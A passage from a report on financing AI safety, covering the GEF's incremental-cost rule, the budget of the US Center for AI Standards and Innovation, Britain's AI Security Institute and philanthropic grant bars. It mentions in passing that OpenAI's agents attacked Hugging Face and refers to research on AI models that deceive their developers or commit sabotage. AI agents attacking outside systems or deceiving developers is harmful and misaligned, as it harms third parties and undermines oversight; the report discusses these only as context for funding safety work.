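| Global environmental objective | 36% | 80% |
| Alternative | 78% | 48% |
| Scope of the analysis | 22% | 49% |
| Costs | 84% | 46% |
| How the parties would reach agreement | 0% | 17% |

The specialists gave credit for material elsewhere in the documents, so a project could score well on an element that its incremental-cost section left out. More than a third of the projects described only one alternative, so they could not show it was the cheapest. More than half gave too little evidence that the GEF's money was additional. Only two of the 79 larger projects stated their costs in present value, although the policy required it. The GEF had already approved all 140 projects, so a poor calculation evidently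 did not prevent a project from getting a grant.

The calculation was probably poor mainly because it came too late to have much effect on the grant. Staff or consultants usually wrote it up after they had designed the project, when the size of the grant was largely fixed. The GEF's secretariat had already agreed on a range with the agencies that develop and run its projects, such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme. They based the range on the money available, the country and how much other funders might contribute.

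Project designers then worked backwards from the grant to the calculation. In the wind farm example, an agency that knew it could get $8m would look for a baseline and partners that justified that amount. One long-serving agency official described how people decided what counted as baseline: "You wave your magic wand and decide." Interviewees called working backwards "retrofitting", or "baseline fudging" when designers adjusted the figures to reach an expected ratio of outside money.

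The report gives two accounts of how the increment was settled, and in neither did the written calculation determine the sum. In the foreword, the head of the evaluation office attributes the increment to early negotiation between the GEF's agents and the recipients over the baseline and the global benefits. The main chapters describe early talks mostly between the secretariat and the agencies, after which recipients learned the total and could negotiate only over which activities the GEF would cover.

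The evaluators concluded that the exercise added no value to the design or running of projects, and the Council broadly agreed. Most interviewees said nobody looked at the calculation again once a project had begun.

A narrow reading of the rule may have done harm in some cases. While preparing a forest project in Ghana in 1996, the World Bank found that most of the incremental cost would fall on villagers who lost access to the forest. The GEF secretariat would not accept local costs as incremental and had the analysis removed. The project later missed many of its conservation goals, although the evaluators did not establish that the secretariat's decision was the cause. In transport projects for Accra and Hanoi, Council members objected to paying for pavements and traffic improvements because their benefits were local. The designers dropped them, even though people were more likely to switch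 to buses if they could walk to the stop, and switching would cut emissions.

### What worked, and what cofinancing proves

The evaluators also found that "the principle of incremental funding is alive and well" in GEF projects. When staff first sketched a project, they asked what global benefit it would bring beyond what the country wanted for itself, and asking this usually shaped the project's aims. In a project to restore riverside forests in São Paulo, state officials worked with the World Bank from the start to separate the local work, which others would fund, from the global work, which the GEF would fund. The question was useful at that stage because the officials could still change the plan.

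The average project had an incremental cost of $13.3m, of which the GEF paid $5.2m and other funders paid $8.1m, or about $1.60 for each GEF dollar. People usually cited a figure of $4, but that includes baseline spending, which by definition would have happened anyway, so it greatly overstates how much the GEF's money attracted.

The evaluators treated outside money as a sign that the GEF's own contribution was additional. This inference is weak because a government that puts $8m into a GEF project may have taken the money from another environmental project, and the evaluators acknowledged that they could not find out. The outside funders might also have paid for the whole project if the GEF had refused to fund it.

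### From a calculation to a line of reasoning

The evaluators recommended dropping the calculation and keeping the reasoning behind it. The Council chose to reform the calculation instead, and in June 2007 it endorsed simplified guidelines, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office (2007). The new process had five steps, none of which involved subtracting a baseline cost: describe what would happen without the GEF, identify the global benefits, set out the expected results, explain the GEF's role, and negotiate what others will pay. A project's final proposal needed only a one-page explanation of how the GEF's part differed from the underlying project.

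The change did not solve the problem of baselines. *An Evaluative Approach to Assessing GEF's Additionality* (2018), by the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, reviewed the documents of 127 projects from three funding periods. Only 54% of the projects adequately explained the GEF's incremental role in the section meant for it, and 61% gave a numerical environmental baseline anywhere in their documents. The share with such a baseline was 64% in the oldest group and 50% in the newest. This shows no sign of improvement, though the newest group had only 16 projects, too few to establish a decline.

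The 2018 review said it was "virtually impossible" to answer what would have happened without the GEF. It proposed looking for additionality in six areas: environmental results, laws, institutions, finance, living standards and innovation. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *An Evaluative Approach to Assessing the GEF's Additionality* (2020) reports that the Council endorsed this framework.

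A wider definition can capture real effects that the old calculation missed, such as a new law on toxic waste. But it also gives a project six ways to claim success, and each claim still needs a baseline. Some of the supporting evidence is thin. In Morocco, for example, the president of a company that treats oil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, said that setting up the plant would have been impossible without the GEF. He may well be right, but as a recipient he had a reason to say so.

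The increment now has even less influence on the size of grants. The GEF Secretariat's *GEF-9 Financial Allocation Principles* (2025), a proposal for the funding period that began in 2026, starts from the total and divides it by subject, with 32–36% for biodiversity and 13–16% for climate change, among others. Much of the money for biodiversity, climate and land would then go into predetermined allocations for each country. A country that put $8m of its allocation into one of the GEF's cross-cutting programmes would receive another $2m as an incentive. All of these sums would be set before anyone calculated a project's increment. The increment still restricts what countries may spend the money on, but it no longer determines how much they get. The evaluators had noticed in 2007 that an earlier system of country allocations made the project-level calculation largely redundant.

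### Two other funds

The GEF also manages two funds that help countries adapt to climate change, the Least Developed Countries Fund and the Special Climate Change Fund. Both follow an "additional cost" rule (GEF, 2011). The baseline is what a country would do if the climate were not changing, and the fund pays for the extra measures that climate change makes necessary. For example, if a bridge would normally cost $10m and raising it above future floods adds $2m, ordinary development money pays the $10m and the fund pays the $2m.

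All the benefits of the higher bridge are local, so the GEF's main rule would give no reason to pay for it. The adaptation funds pay because climate change has imposed a cost on a vulnerable country. The bridge's additional cost of $2m is easy to estimate because an engineer can price both designs. The additional cost of a farming programme is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe how farmers would have behaved in a stable climate. The funds also allow a sliding scale as a standard way to set their share.

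The Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to comply with the Montreal Protocol, has had much less trouble with incremental costs. The treaty's parties could list what the fund should pay for, including substitute chemicals, factory conversions and the retraining of workers. For example, a factory that makes refrigerators with an ozone-destroying gas can make the same refrigerators after switching to another gas. The owner knows what the present equipment and gas cost, and suppliers can quote for replacements. If converting the production line costs $2m and the new gas adds $500,000 over an agreed period (again, invented figures), the incremental cost is $2.5m.

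The GEF Evaluation Office reported that this approach had "encountered few problems" because the baseline and the alternative were relatively easy to determine. It relied on a review of documents and did not audit the Multilateral Fund's projects as it had the GEF's own. Its explanation is still plausible, because the GEF's projects show a similar pattern. The calculation was fairly straightforward for early climate projects that replaced one piece of equipment with another, and became harder as the GEF moved towards training officials and changing markets. Specialists rated climate projects strong or adequate on 62% of the criteria, biodiversity projects on 53% and projects on shared waters on 40%. Different people graded each field, which may account for some of the differences.

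### When the rule works, and how AI safety compares

The record of these funds suggests three conditions for paying only the additional cost. Someone other than the recipient must be able to observe the baseline. A defined alternative must do the same job and have a price. The recipient must be unwilling to pay for the wider benefit without help. The refrigerator factory meets all three conditions. The funder must also calculate the additional cost before it sets the grant. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does this by working out the gap between existing finance and the cost of a country's goals before it decides on the overall funding.

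Paying only the additional cost requires a baseline, which is often hard to establish for AI safety work. A developer's accounts show what it spends on safety now, but a funder needs to know what the developer would spend on safety for its next model without the funding, and plans change quickly. If a public fund had offered in July 2026 to pay for wider monitoring of Astra, for example, it would have paid for something that OpenAI was about to do anyway.

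The 1996 GEF policy favoured baselines taken from national plans that existed before the project, since those are harder to tailor to a grant. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's published safety policy, but the developer can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general commitment to pause. Under an incremental-cost rule, such a change would lower the company's baseline and raise what a fund might owe it for the same precautions. Legal minimum standards would be a firmer baseline, because a single company cannot lower them to get more money.

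Paying only the additional cost requires a known alternative with a price that can be compared to the baseline. Some safeguards meet this condition well. OpenAI's estimate of the computing that monitoring needs, for example, gives a rough price for adding monitoring to a given model. Other safety work can't be priced this way. Researchers trying to make future systems reliably follow their developers' intentions don't yet have a finished method to price. A funder can still pay for their research, but it would be covering salaries rather than the cost of a known alternative.

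AI safety only partly meets the condition that the recipient would not pay for the work itself. Most of the people whom a catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers or shareholders, so the developer has too little reason to pay for their protection, much as a country has too little reason to cut carbon emissions. But developers do gain from some safeguards, because good security protects their models from theft and reliable models sell better. A university laboratory with no product is more likely to need the grant, although a philanthropist still has to judge whether another donor would have paid.

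These conditions tend to conflict. Developers often have their own reasons to buy the safeguards that are easiest to price, and the research that no company would fund usually has no defined alternative against which to measure its additional cost.

This approach may best suit work that makes one company's safety methods useful to others. Suppose a developer has spent $2m on a test for dangerous abilities in its own models, and would need another $500,000 to adapt it for its rivals and support them in using it. An auditor could check the $2m, and engineers could estimate the cost of the extra work. The company would have little reason to pay for helping its competitors. A fund could reasonably offer the $500,000 if it also had evidence that the test was worth sharing.

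## How governments fund AI safety institutes: last year's budget plus an increase

Legislatures rarely try to estimate a baseline, as environmental funds do. They usually start from last year's budget instead.

*The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, describes this habit and concludes that last year's budget is the strongest influence on this year's. An agency's officials expect to keep their base and get a fair share of any general increase. They ask for somewhat more than they had, and the appropriations committees, which see themselves as guardians of the Treasury, cut the request. Wildavsky looked at 37 domestic agencies over twelve years. In about a third of cases, an agency's funding changed by 5% or less from one year to the next, and in about half by 10% or less.

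Legislators have practical reasons to start from last year's budget. A committee has a few months and a small staff to review thousands of budget lines, and it has no common unit for comparing neutron research with tests of AI models. Looking only at the changes makes the job manageable. It also avoids reopening old bargains, and it lets agencies hire people and sign leases with some idea of next year's funding.

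A recent example is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American AI safety centre. Its programme to help small manufacturers received $175m in both 2025 and 2026. The Trump administration requested no money for the programme in 2027, and the House bill put back exactly $175m, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by two NIST budget officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). But lawmakers do not always keep to the previous year's budget. The same bill would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%, to slightly less than the administration requested.

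The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied federal budgets since 1947 and found that most changes were tiny, but huge ones were more common than they would be if changes followed a bell curve. They think this happens because politicians ignore a problem for years and then all turn to it at once. A disaster could therefore raise a small office's budget far above the previous year's.

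### Starting from zero

Zero-based budgeting was an attempt to stop basing each year's budget on the previous year's. Peter Pyhrr developed it at the electronics company Texas Instruments around 1970. Jimmy Carter adopted it as governor of Georgia and brought it to the federal government as president in 1977.

Under this method, managers divide their work into "decision packages". Each package describes an activity, what it costs and what would happen if nobody did it. Managers prepare versions of each package at several spending levels, at least one below the current level. Their superiors then rank all the packages together and fund them in order until the money runs out.

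In practice, federal agencies often set the lowest level at a fixed percentage of their existing budget, which restored the old base. The method also produced a lot of paperwork, and the Reagan administration dropped it in 1981. Wildavsky had expected these problems. He and a colleague had studied an earlier attempt at the Department of Agriculture, where officials did weeks of extra work but changed very few decisions.

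Those failures came from applying the method to whole departments every year. Starting from zero is more practical for a single new office, which has few activities to cost and no long record to rely on.

### What the American centre asked for

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber attacks or chemical weapons.

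NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* follows Wildavsky's description almost exactly. It starts with the $56.0m that NIST's AI work received in 2026 and adds $0.9m, mainly for inflation, to reach a "2027 base". NIST then asks for a "program change" of $16.1m, all for CAISI. The submission describes the base in a few sentences but itemises the increase down to the salaries of 34 new posts.

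NIST says the increase is meant to speed up AI innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad, and "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". These sound like reasons for capability spending, but $11m of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, including tests for security flaws and threats to national security. The other $5m would go to research and published evaluations, which NIST says would promote AI that protects free speech and American values.

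The centre's official purpose has changed much more than its work. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its change of name in 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, then gave the centre the job of evaluating AI for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent, said that it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*).

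The centre's appropriation was $10m in 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Two administrations with opposed views of AI safety thus spent the same amount on much the same office. Wildavsky admired this kind of stability, and it probably helped the centre to survive. It also means that neither administration's reasons for funding the centre determined the sum.

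### Ten, eleven or fifteen million

Published figures for CAISI's present budget, and for the 2027 request, differ because they count different things:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Congress | The most that CAISI could receive from the 2026 appropriation |
| $11m | NIST | CAISI's base for 2027 |
| $15m | Institute for Progress | The appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
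| $27m | NIST's budget submission | The base plus a $16m increase |
| $28m | NIST's slides | The base plus a $17m increase |

The $10m comes from the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the statement as giving CAISI "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55m for all of NIST's AI work. NIST's base is $1m higher, and NIST doesn't explain why. Its total for AI is also $1m higher, at $56m, so it may have given CAISI the extra million.

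The two totals for 2027 probably differ because only one includes the adjustment for inflation. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) divides the $17.0m increase for NIST's AI work into $0.947m of inflation adjustments and $16.053m for CAISI. NIST appears to count both amounts as CAISI's in its slides.

The $15m is an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. CAISI also had a $10m loan over 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems. The loan gave CAISI more money in those years without raising the base budget to which later increases are added. It may also reduce later budgets, because the fund's managers have moved towards demanding full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

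How generous the request looks depends on the baseline. The $27m requested is 145% more than $11m, but 80% more than the $15m that CAISI actually had to spend.

### Costing each task

The Institute for Progress asked what CAISI's assigned work would cost, instead of starting from last year's budget. It took the tasks from Lutnick's statement and from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It then talked to organisations that evaluate AI, estimated how many people each task needed, and compared its estimates with staff numbers at similar bodies.

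Each technical employee costs about $350,000 in this estimate. That is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. The think tank added managers and support staff, and a further 10% of salaries for overhead. It then added 10% of that total for contractors and 8% for computing.

| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m |
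| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m |
| Following AI progress and running the tests | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2m |
| Support staff, overhead, contractors and computing | about $32m |
| Total | $84m |

A "limited" CAISI would cost $26m. It could run basic tests for the worst risks but would have little capacity to help industry deal with AI-related attacks or to work with the intelligence agencies. These two versions resemble the decision packages of zero-based budgeting. NIST's $27m request would pay for roughly the limited version.

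This costing is clearly better than adding a percentage to $10m, because a sceptic can argue that a task is unnecessary or that it needs ten people instead of twenty. But some of the inputs are weak. Overhead, contractors and computing are all calculated as percentages of staff costs, so an error in the number of staff changes the whole total. If CAISI needed a fifth fewer people, the $84m would fall to about $67m. The estimate for computing is only about $6m, and a centre that tests AI agents on long tasks could easily need more. The think tank also describes the total as "at least" $84m in its summary but "up to" $84m in its appendix.

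The estimate also took the list of tasks as given, including defending American companies against foreign regulation, which a funder concerned with safety might not want to pay for. It gives no total between $26m and $84m, so a committee with $40m to spend can't tell from the totals which tasks to add first.

Costing the tasks does not show that they are worth the money. The Institute for Progress calls $84m "an exceptional return on investment" because it is the price of a single F-35 fighter. That shows the government could afford CAISI, but not what it would get in return. The think tank also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850m a year to match Britain's institute as a share of government spending. This comparison does not show that the money would be well spent either, because the cost of testing a model does not depend on the size of the national budget.

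As a rough test, at $10m per life, the extra $16m would pay for itself if it prevented an average of 1.6 deaths a year, and an increase from $11m to $84m would need to prevent 7.3. An office that might catch one dangerous flaw before terrorists did could plausibly prevent that many, but nobody has published evidence of how often it would catch one.

Many of CAISI's supporters did not name a sum. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including the software company Workday and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote to the leaders of the House appropriations committee. They cited last year's $10m and urged Congress to increase it, arguing that NIST's work supports American competitiveness, builds public trust in AI and protects the public from harm. Those reasons would justify $12m as well as $84m. The Institute for Progress also signed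 the letter, so the groups may have left out a figure so that they could all agree.

### What the attack on Hugging Face changed

Obernolte's bill would authorise $20m a year for CAISI. An authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees decide separately how much to provide. The House science committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At that meeting Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100m but withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know what CAISI would need.

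Less than a month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 22 July, Obernolte said the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that CAISI would need close to $100m a year, the same figure he gave in June. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources.

It did not change CAISI's budget either. The centre still had $10m a year in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, although OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more. Congress had not enacted any figure for 2027. Temporary funding laws, like the one that The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) describes, normally continue last year's spending with no increase.

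The House appropriators could not have taken the attack into account because they approved their bill before it, on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate's bill would give NIST $1.1bn, well above the $854m the administration proposed and close to NIST's 2026 budget excluding one-off projects. But neither the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* nor NIST's summary of the House bill gives a sum for CAISI.

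An older agency may have gained more from the incident. Republicans moved to restore money and staff to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) after the attack, according to Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026). Raw Story was relaying another report, so the link to the attack is uncertain. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators proposed additional funding and protection for CISA's staff in November. CISA defends computer networks, so it was a sensible agency to fund after a cyber attack. Congress could also restore CISA's large earlier budget, whereas CAISI had no larger earlier budget to restore.

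### Britain's larger base

The British AI Security Institute has three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press puts the institute's budget at eight times CAISI's. The two ratios agree if Transformer counted CAISI's loan, because almost six times $15m (with the loan) and eight times $10m (without it) both give about $80m to $90m. The institute's own figure of £66m a year is consistent with that range.

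Britain started from a round number rather than from the cost of specific tasks. In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100m for a taskforce that would help the country build and adopt safe AI, before it had appointed anyone to lead it. The money was therefore intended partly to build AI capability. That November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed, and promised to continue the yearly funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The £120m that the Treasury announced in October 2026 came on top of that base.

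Like the United States, Britain funds its institute with last year's budget plus an increase. The main difference is that Britain started with a larger budget. British departments also get budgets that cover several years, which makes it easier to hire people for long projects. An American agency may not know its budget until months after the fiscal year has begun.

British officials do have to meet one further requirement. The Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to judging public spending, asks for a business case in five parts:

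- The strategic case explains why the government should act and what it wants to achieve.
- The economic case compares the costs and benefits to society of several options, including carrying on as before.
- The commercial case shows that suppliers can provide what the project needs.
- The financial case shows that the department can afford it.
- The management case sets out who will do the work and how they will check the results.

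Officials should discount future benefits, usually at 3.5% a year, and correct for the tendency to underestimate costs. If they can't put a money value on a benefit, they should still describe and weigh it.

A proper economic case for the £120m would estimate what the institute could test with that sum, and with more or less. The Treasury's announcement did not include this comparison, but departments often keep their business cases private, so officials may have made one. Even then, the method would not give them the probability of an AI disaster. A ministry can also choose the total first and write the case afterwards, much as the GEF's project designers worked backwards from their grants.

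The institute also grows through its Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27m that pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions. The fund began in July 2025 with £15m from several governments, charities and companies. The largest grants are around £1m, and Amazon's cloud business contributes computing. Because universities and other groups employ the researchers, the fund can expand faster than the institute can hire.

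Pooling money may not increase total spending on research, because the AI companies that contribute might have paid for similar work themselves. Accepting their money can also look like a conflict of interest for an institute that tests their models, even if the money goes to outside researchers. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST in a similar way, and that foundation would face the same objection.

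### How fast a new office can grow

The main fault of incremental budgeting for AI safety is that a new office starts small and its later budgets depend little on the size of the threat. If CAISI's budget grew from $10m by 50% a year, a rate the agencies Wildavsky studied would have considered extraordinary, it would take six years to pass $84m. If it doubled every year, it would reach $80m in three. By then, any 2026 estimate of the work needed would be out of date.

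Defenders of gradual growth reply that an office can't use a sudden increase well. NIST's accounts partly support this. Congress gave NIST $51.0m for AI work in 2025, and NIST committed only $38.2m of it, about three quarters. The figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so CAISI may have committed a larger or smaller share. They also don't show why the money went unspent. A new administration and a federal hiring freeze that year could have slowed spending regardless of how many good evaluators were available.

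Even so, hiring is difficult. Kratsios told Congress that the people CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and the highest salary among the new posts in NIST's request is $169,279. Turnover among directors has been a bigger problem. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST was still filling in that November.

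In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer. NIST's only measure of what the $16m increase would buy is the number of these assessments published, and it promised eight for 2027 instead of four. If the ban continued, that number would be zero even if CAISI used the money to double its testing.

The limit on growth is therefore a good argument against giving CAISI $84m in a single year, but a weaker one for giving it only $10m. The administration did not apply the same reasoning to the Pentagon's drone office, for which it sought a far larger increase. Some spending also doesn't depend on hiring. CAISI could use more computing power almost at once, and it could pay outside laboratories to develop tests while it recruited its own staff.

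Under ordinary incremental budgeting, an office that hires slowly in its first year may seem not to have needed the increase, and appropriators may then cut the base budget it has to grow from. To avoid this, Congress could approve the full plan and release the money for new staff as CAISI filled the posts. It could also let CAISI keep unspent money. NIST planned to commit $70.0m to AI in 2026, $14m more than that year's appropriation, mostly by using money left over from 2025.

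## How philanthropic funders decide which AI safety grants are worth their cost

A philanthropic funder doesn't answer to voters and can spend the same dollar on AI safety or malaria nets, or keep it for next year. Many of the largest AI safety funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar. These funders usually choose a field first, then compare each possible grant with a funding bar, the lowest return per dollar they will accept.

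### Choosing a field

Funders judge a field by its importance (how much good it would do to solve the whole problem), its neglectedness (how little other people spend on it) and its tractability (how much progress more money would buy). Multiplying the three gives the value of an extra dollar:

good done per extra dollar = good done by solving the whole problem × share of the problem that 1% more spending would solve × percentage by which one dollar raises spending

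Suppose that solving AI safety completely would lower the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, and that 1% more spending would solve 0.05% of the problem (the numbers are invented). If the field spends $500m a year, another $5m is a 1% increase and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the field spends $5bn a year, the same $5m is a 0.1% increase and lowers it by one in a million.

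Tractability plays the same role here as effectiveness does in Jones's estimate of a national total, and the evidence for it is no better. Neglectedness is easier to measure but can mislead, since a field may have little money because nobody has found anything that works.

The philanthropies on Manifund's list expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If they were the only funders and nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would now do less than a third as much good as a year earlier. But Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable. Technical safety research had earlier lacked useful lines of research, but by early 2025 it mainly lacked money and talent.

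People who agree on the three criteria can still disagree about how to rank problems. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses the criteria to compare preventing near-term catastrophes with improving the future that humanity gets if it survives. It rates improving the future as the larger and more neglected problem but probably the less tractable one, and concludes that the two have roughly similar priority. A funder who considered improving the future ten times less tractable than Forethought does would put nearly all their money into preventing near-term catastrophes.

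### Comparing grants with a bar

Within AI safety, a funder can estimate the return on each grant:

risk reduced per dollar = (chance of success × reduction in risk if it succeeds × additional share) ÷ cost

The additional share is the chance that the project would not have happened without this funder. For example, a laboratory might want $10m to develop a way to detect sabotage by AI models. If the project has a 20% chance of succeeding, and success would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 10,000, the expected reduction is 20 in a million. If there is a 50% chance that another donor would pay if this one refused, the additional share is 50%, and the additional reduction is 10 in a million, or one in a million for each $1m.

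The funder has three other proposals, also invented:

| Project | Cost | Expected reduction in risk (per million) | Additional share | Additional reduction per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | $2m | 3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Sabotage detection | $10m | 20 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Computing for an established laboratory | $20m | 20 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Policy institute | $5m | 15 | 20% | 0.6 |

A funder with $32m would pay for the first three grants, so its bar would be about 0.9. With another $5m it could also fund the policy institute, and the bar would fall to 0.6. If the funder ignored additionality, the policy institute would rank first, with a return of 3.0.

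This treatment of additionality is slightly too harsh. If another donor would have paid for the policy institute, that donor now has $5m to spend on something else. If other donors' next-best grants return 0.5 per $1m, counting the money that each grant frees raises the policy institute to 1.0 and the computing grant to only 0.95, which reverses their order. A funder therefore needs to know both whether other donors would give and how well they would otherwise spend the money.

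All four projects would easily pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. By Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic, $1m pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk of catastrophe by about one in 650 million, and the weakest project here does hundreds of times better. Because nearly every project passes this test, a funder with limited money can't use it to choose among them. The funder can use the bar instead, provided the estimates are good enough to put the projects in the right order.

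### GiveWell's published threshold

GiveWell, which mostly funds health programmes in poor countries, publishes a numerical threshold for how cost-effective a grant must be. The threshold is a multiple of a benchmark derived from an older estimate of the good done by giving cash to very poor households. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the organisation lowered the threshold that year from eight times the benchmark to six.

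GiveWell sets the threshold at the level where it expects to have enough money to fund everything above it, so the threshold falls when it expects more donations. It committed $418m in 2025 and thought it might commit nearly $1bn or more in 2026. GiveWell estimated that the lower threshold might add about $90m of grants this year, although most of the programmes it funds are well above the threshold.

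An outsider can use these numbers to work out that a grant at the new threshold does a quarter less good per dollar than one at the old threshold. A critic who thinks GiveWell has overrated a programme can also say by how much.

Berger's letter says that an extra dollar should do about as much good in one of Coefficient Giving's funds as in any other, and that where it doesn't, money should move to the fund with the higher return. Berger writes that if an opportunity "clears the cost-effectiveness bar, you should fund it". The letter gives no unit for measuring AI grants and no threshold that they have to reach, and Coefficient Giving's September account of its AI grants doesn't give a number for AI safety either.

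An outsider therefore can't tell whether Coefficient Giving lowered its bar as its giving grew. By GiveWell's logic, the bar should have fallen unless the supply of good projects grew as fast as the money. Coefficient Giving says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, but that could be because the field has improved or because the bar has fallen.

A published cost-effectiveness bar for AI safety grants would be much less reliable than GiveWell's. GiveWell can draw on trials of malaria nets and records of child deaths, whereas an estimate that a laboratory will lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a million rests on judgment. But even a rough figure, published every year, would show whether the bar was rising or falling.

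### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351m in 2025. The funder expected to commit more than $1bn in 2026. In August alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025.

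In March, Berger hoped AI giving would rise dramatically in 2026 but warned that it might not, because staff might spend their time helping to create organisations that could absorb large sums later.

Manifund describes the $1bn as allocated to all catastrophic risks, but Coefficient Giving's September post gives its figure for AI work alone and reports biosecurity separately. Grantees will not spend all the money in 2026, since some of the commitments cover two or three years.

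The post names several large grants:

- $160m for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will carry out alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. This is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.
- More than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to deceive their developers. Its chief scientist helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.
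- $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. This is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years.

Coefficient Giving justifies these choices by describing the organisations' work and track records, but it does not estimate how much any of the grants would reduce risk. Such an estimate would be especially hard for Epoch AI, because better data reduces risk only if somebody uses it to make a better decision.

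### The case for spending quickly

Coefficient Giving's first reason for expanding is that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution, may arrive within a few years. The official who leads its AI and biosecurity grants now expects it sooner than before because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using the models.

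If there is a 50% chance that such AI arrives within four years, a safety method that is ready in year five has a 50% chance of being too late. This favours quick projects. A programme that recruits undergraduates may lose most of its value, and a short deadline can make a hard research problem less tractable. Coefficient Giving says that most of its work is worth doing even if such AI takes longer to arrive. One of its teams plans for early arrival, while the others spread their grants across a range of possible arrival dates.

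The second reason to give now is that much more philanthropic money may be on its way, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and can double its staff each year without losing quality. With money now, it could have forty researchers in two years. If the money comes only then, it will still have about ten. Coefficient Giving therefore thinks money received today is worth more than money received in two years. The argument is weaker for organisations that could buy more computing power when the new donors appear.

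Nobody knows how large this wave of funding will be. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated it at $40bn a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. That would be more than twenty times what the philanthropies on Manifund's list plan to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving says the amount and timing are unclear. One of the two companies, Anthropic, has since gone public, and had done so by late November according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

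Much of the safety money would depend on the price of AI companies' shares. Chen, who founded Manifund, asked people familiar with the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the main existing donors, also have much of their wealth invested in AI. Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much for safety, since funding would be less useful if AI had stalled. A crash may indeed matter little for the risk, but a laboratory that had tripled its staff would still have to pay their salaries.

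Owning AI shares can also give a donor a conflict of interest, since the rules a grantee wants may lose the donor money. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving said in October that when it or Good Ventures invests in an AI or biosecurity company, by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This rule doesn't cover how Coefficient Giving's donors made their fortunes. Astralis, a smaller funder, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

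### Approving a grant in twelve days

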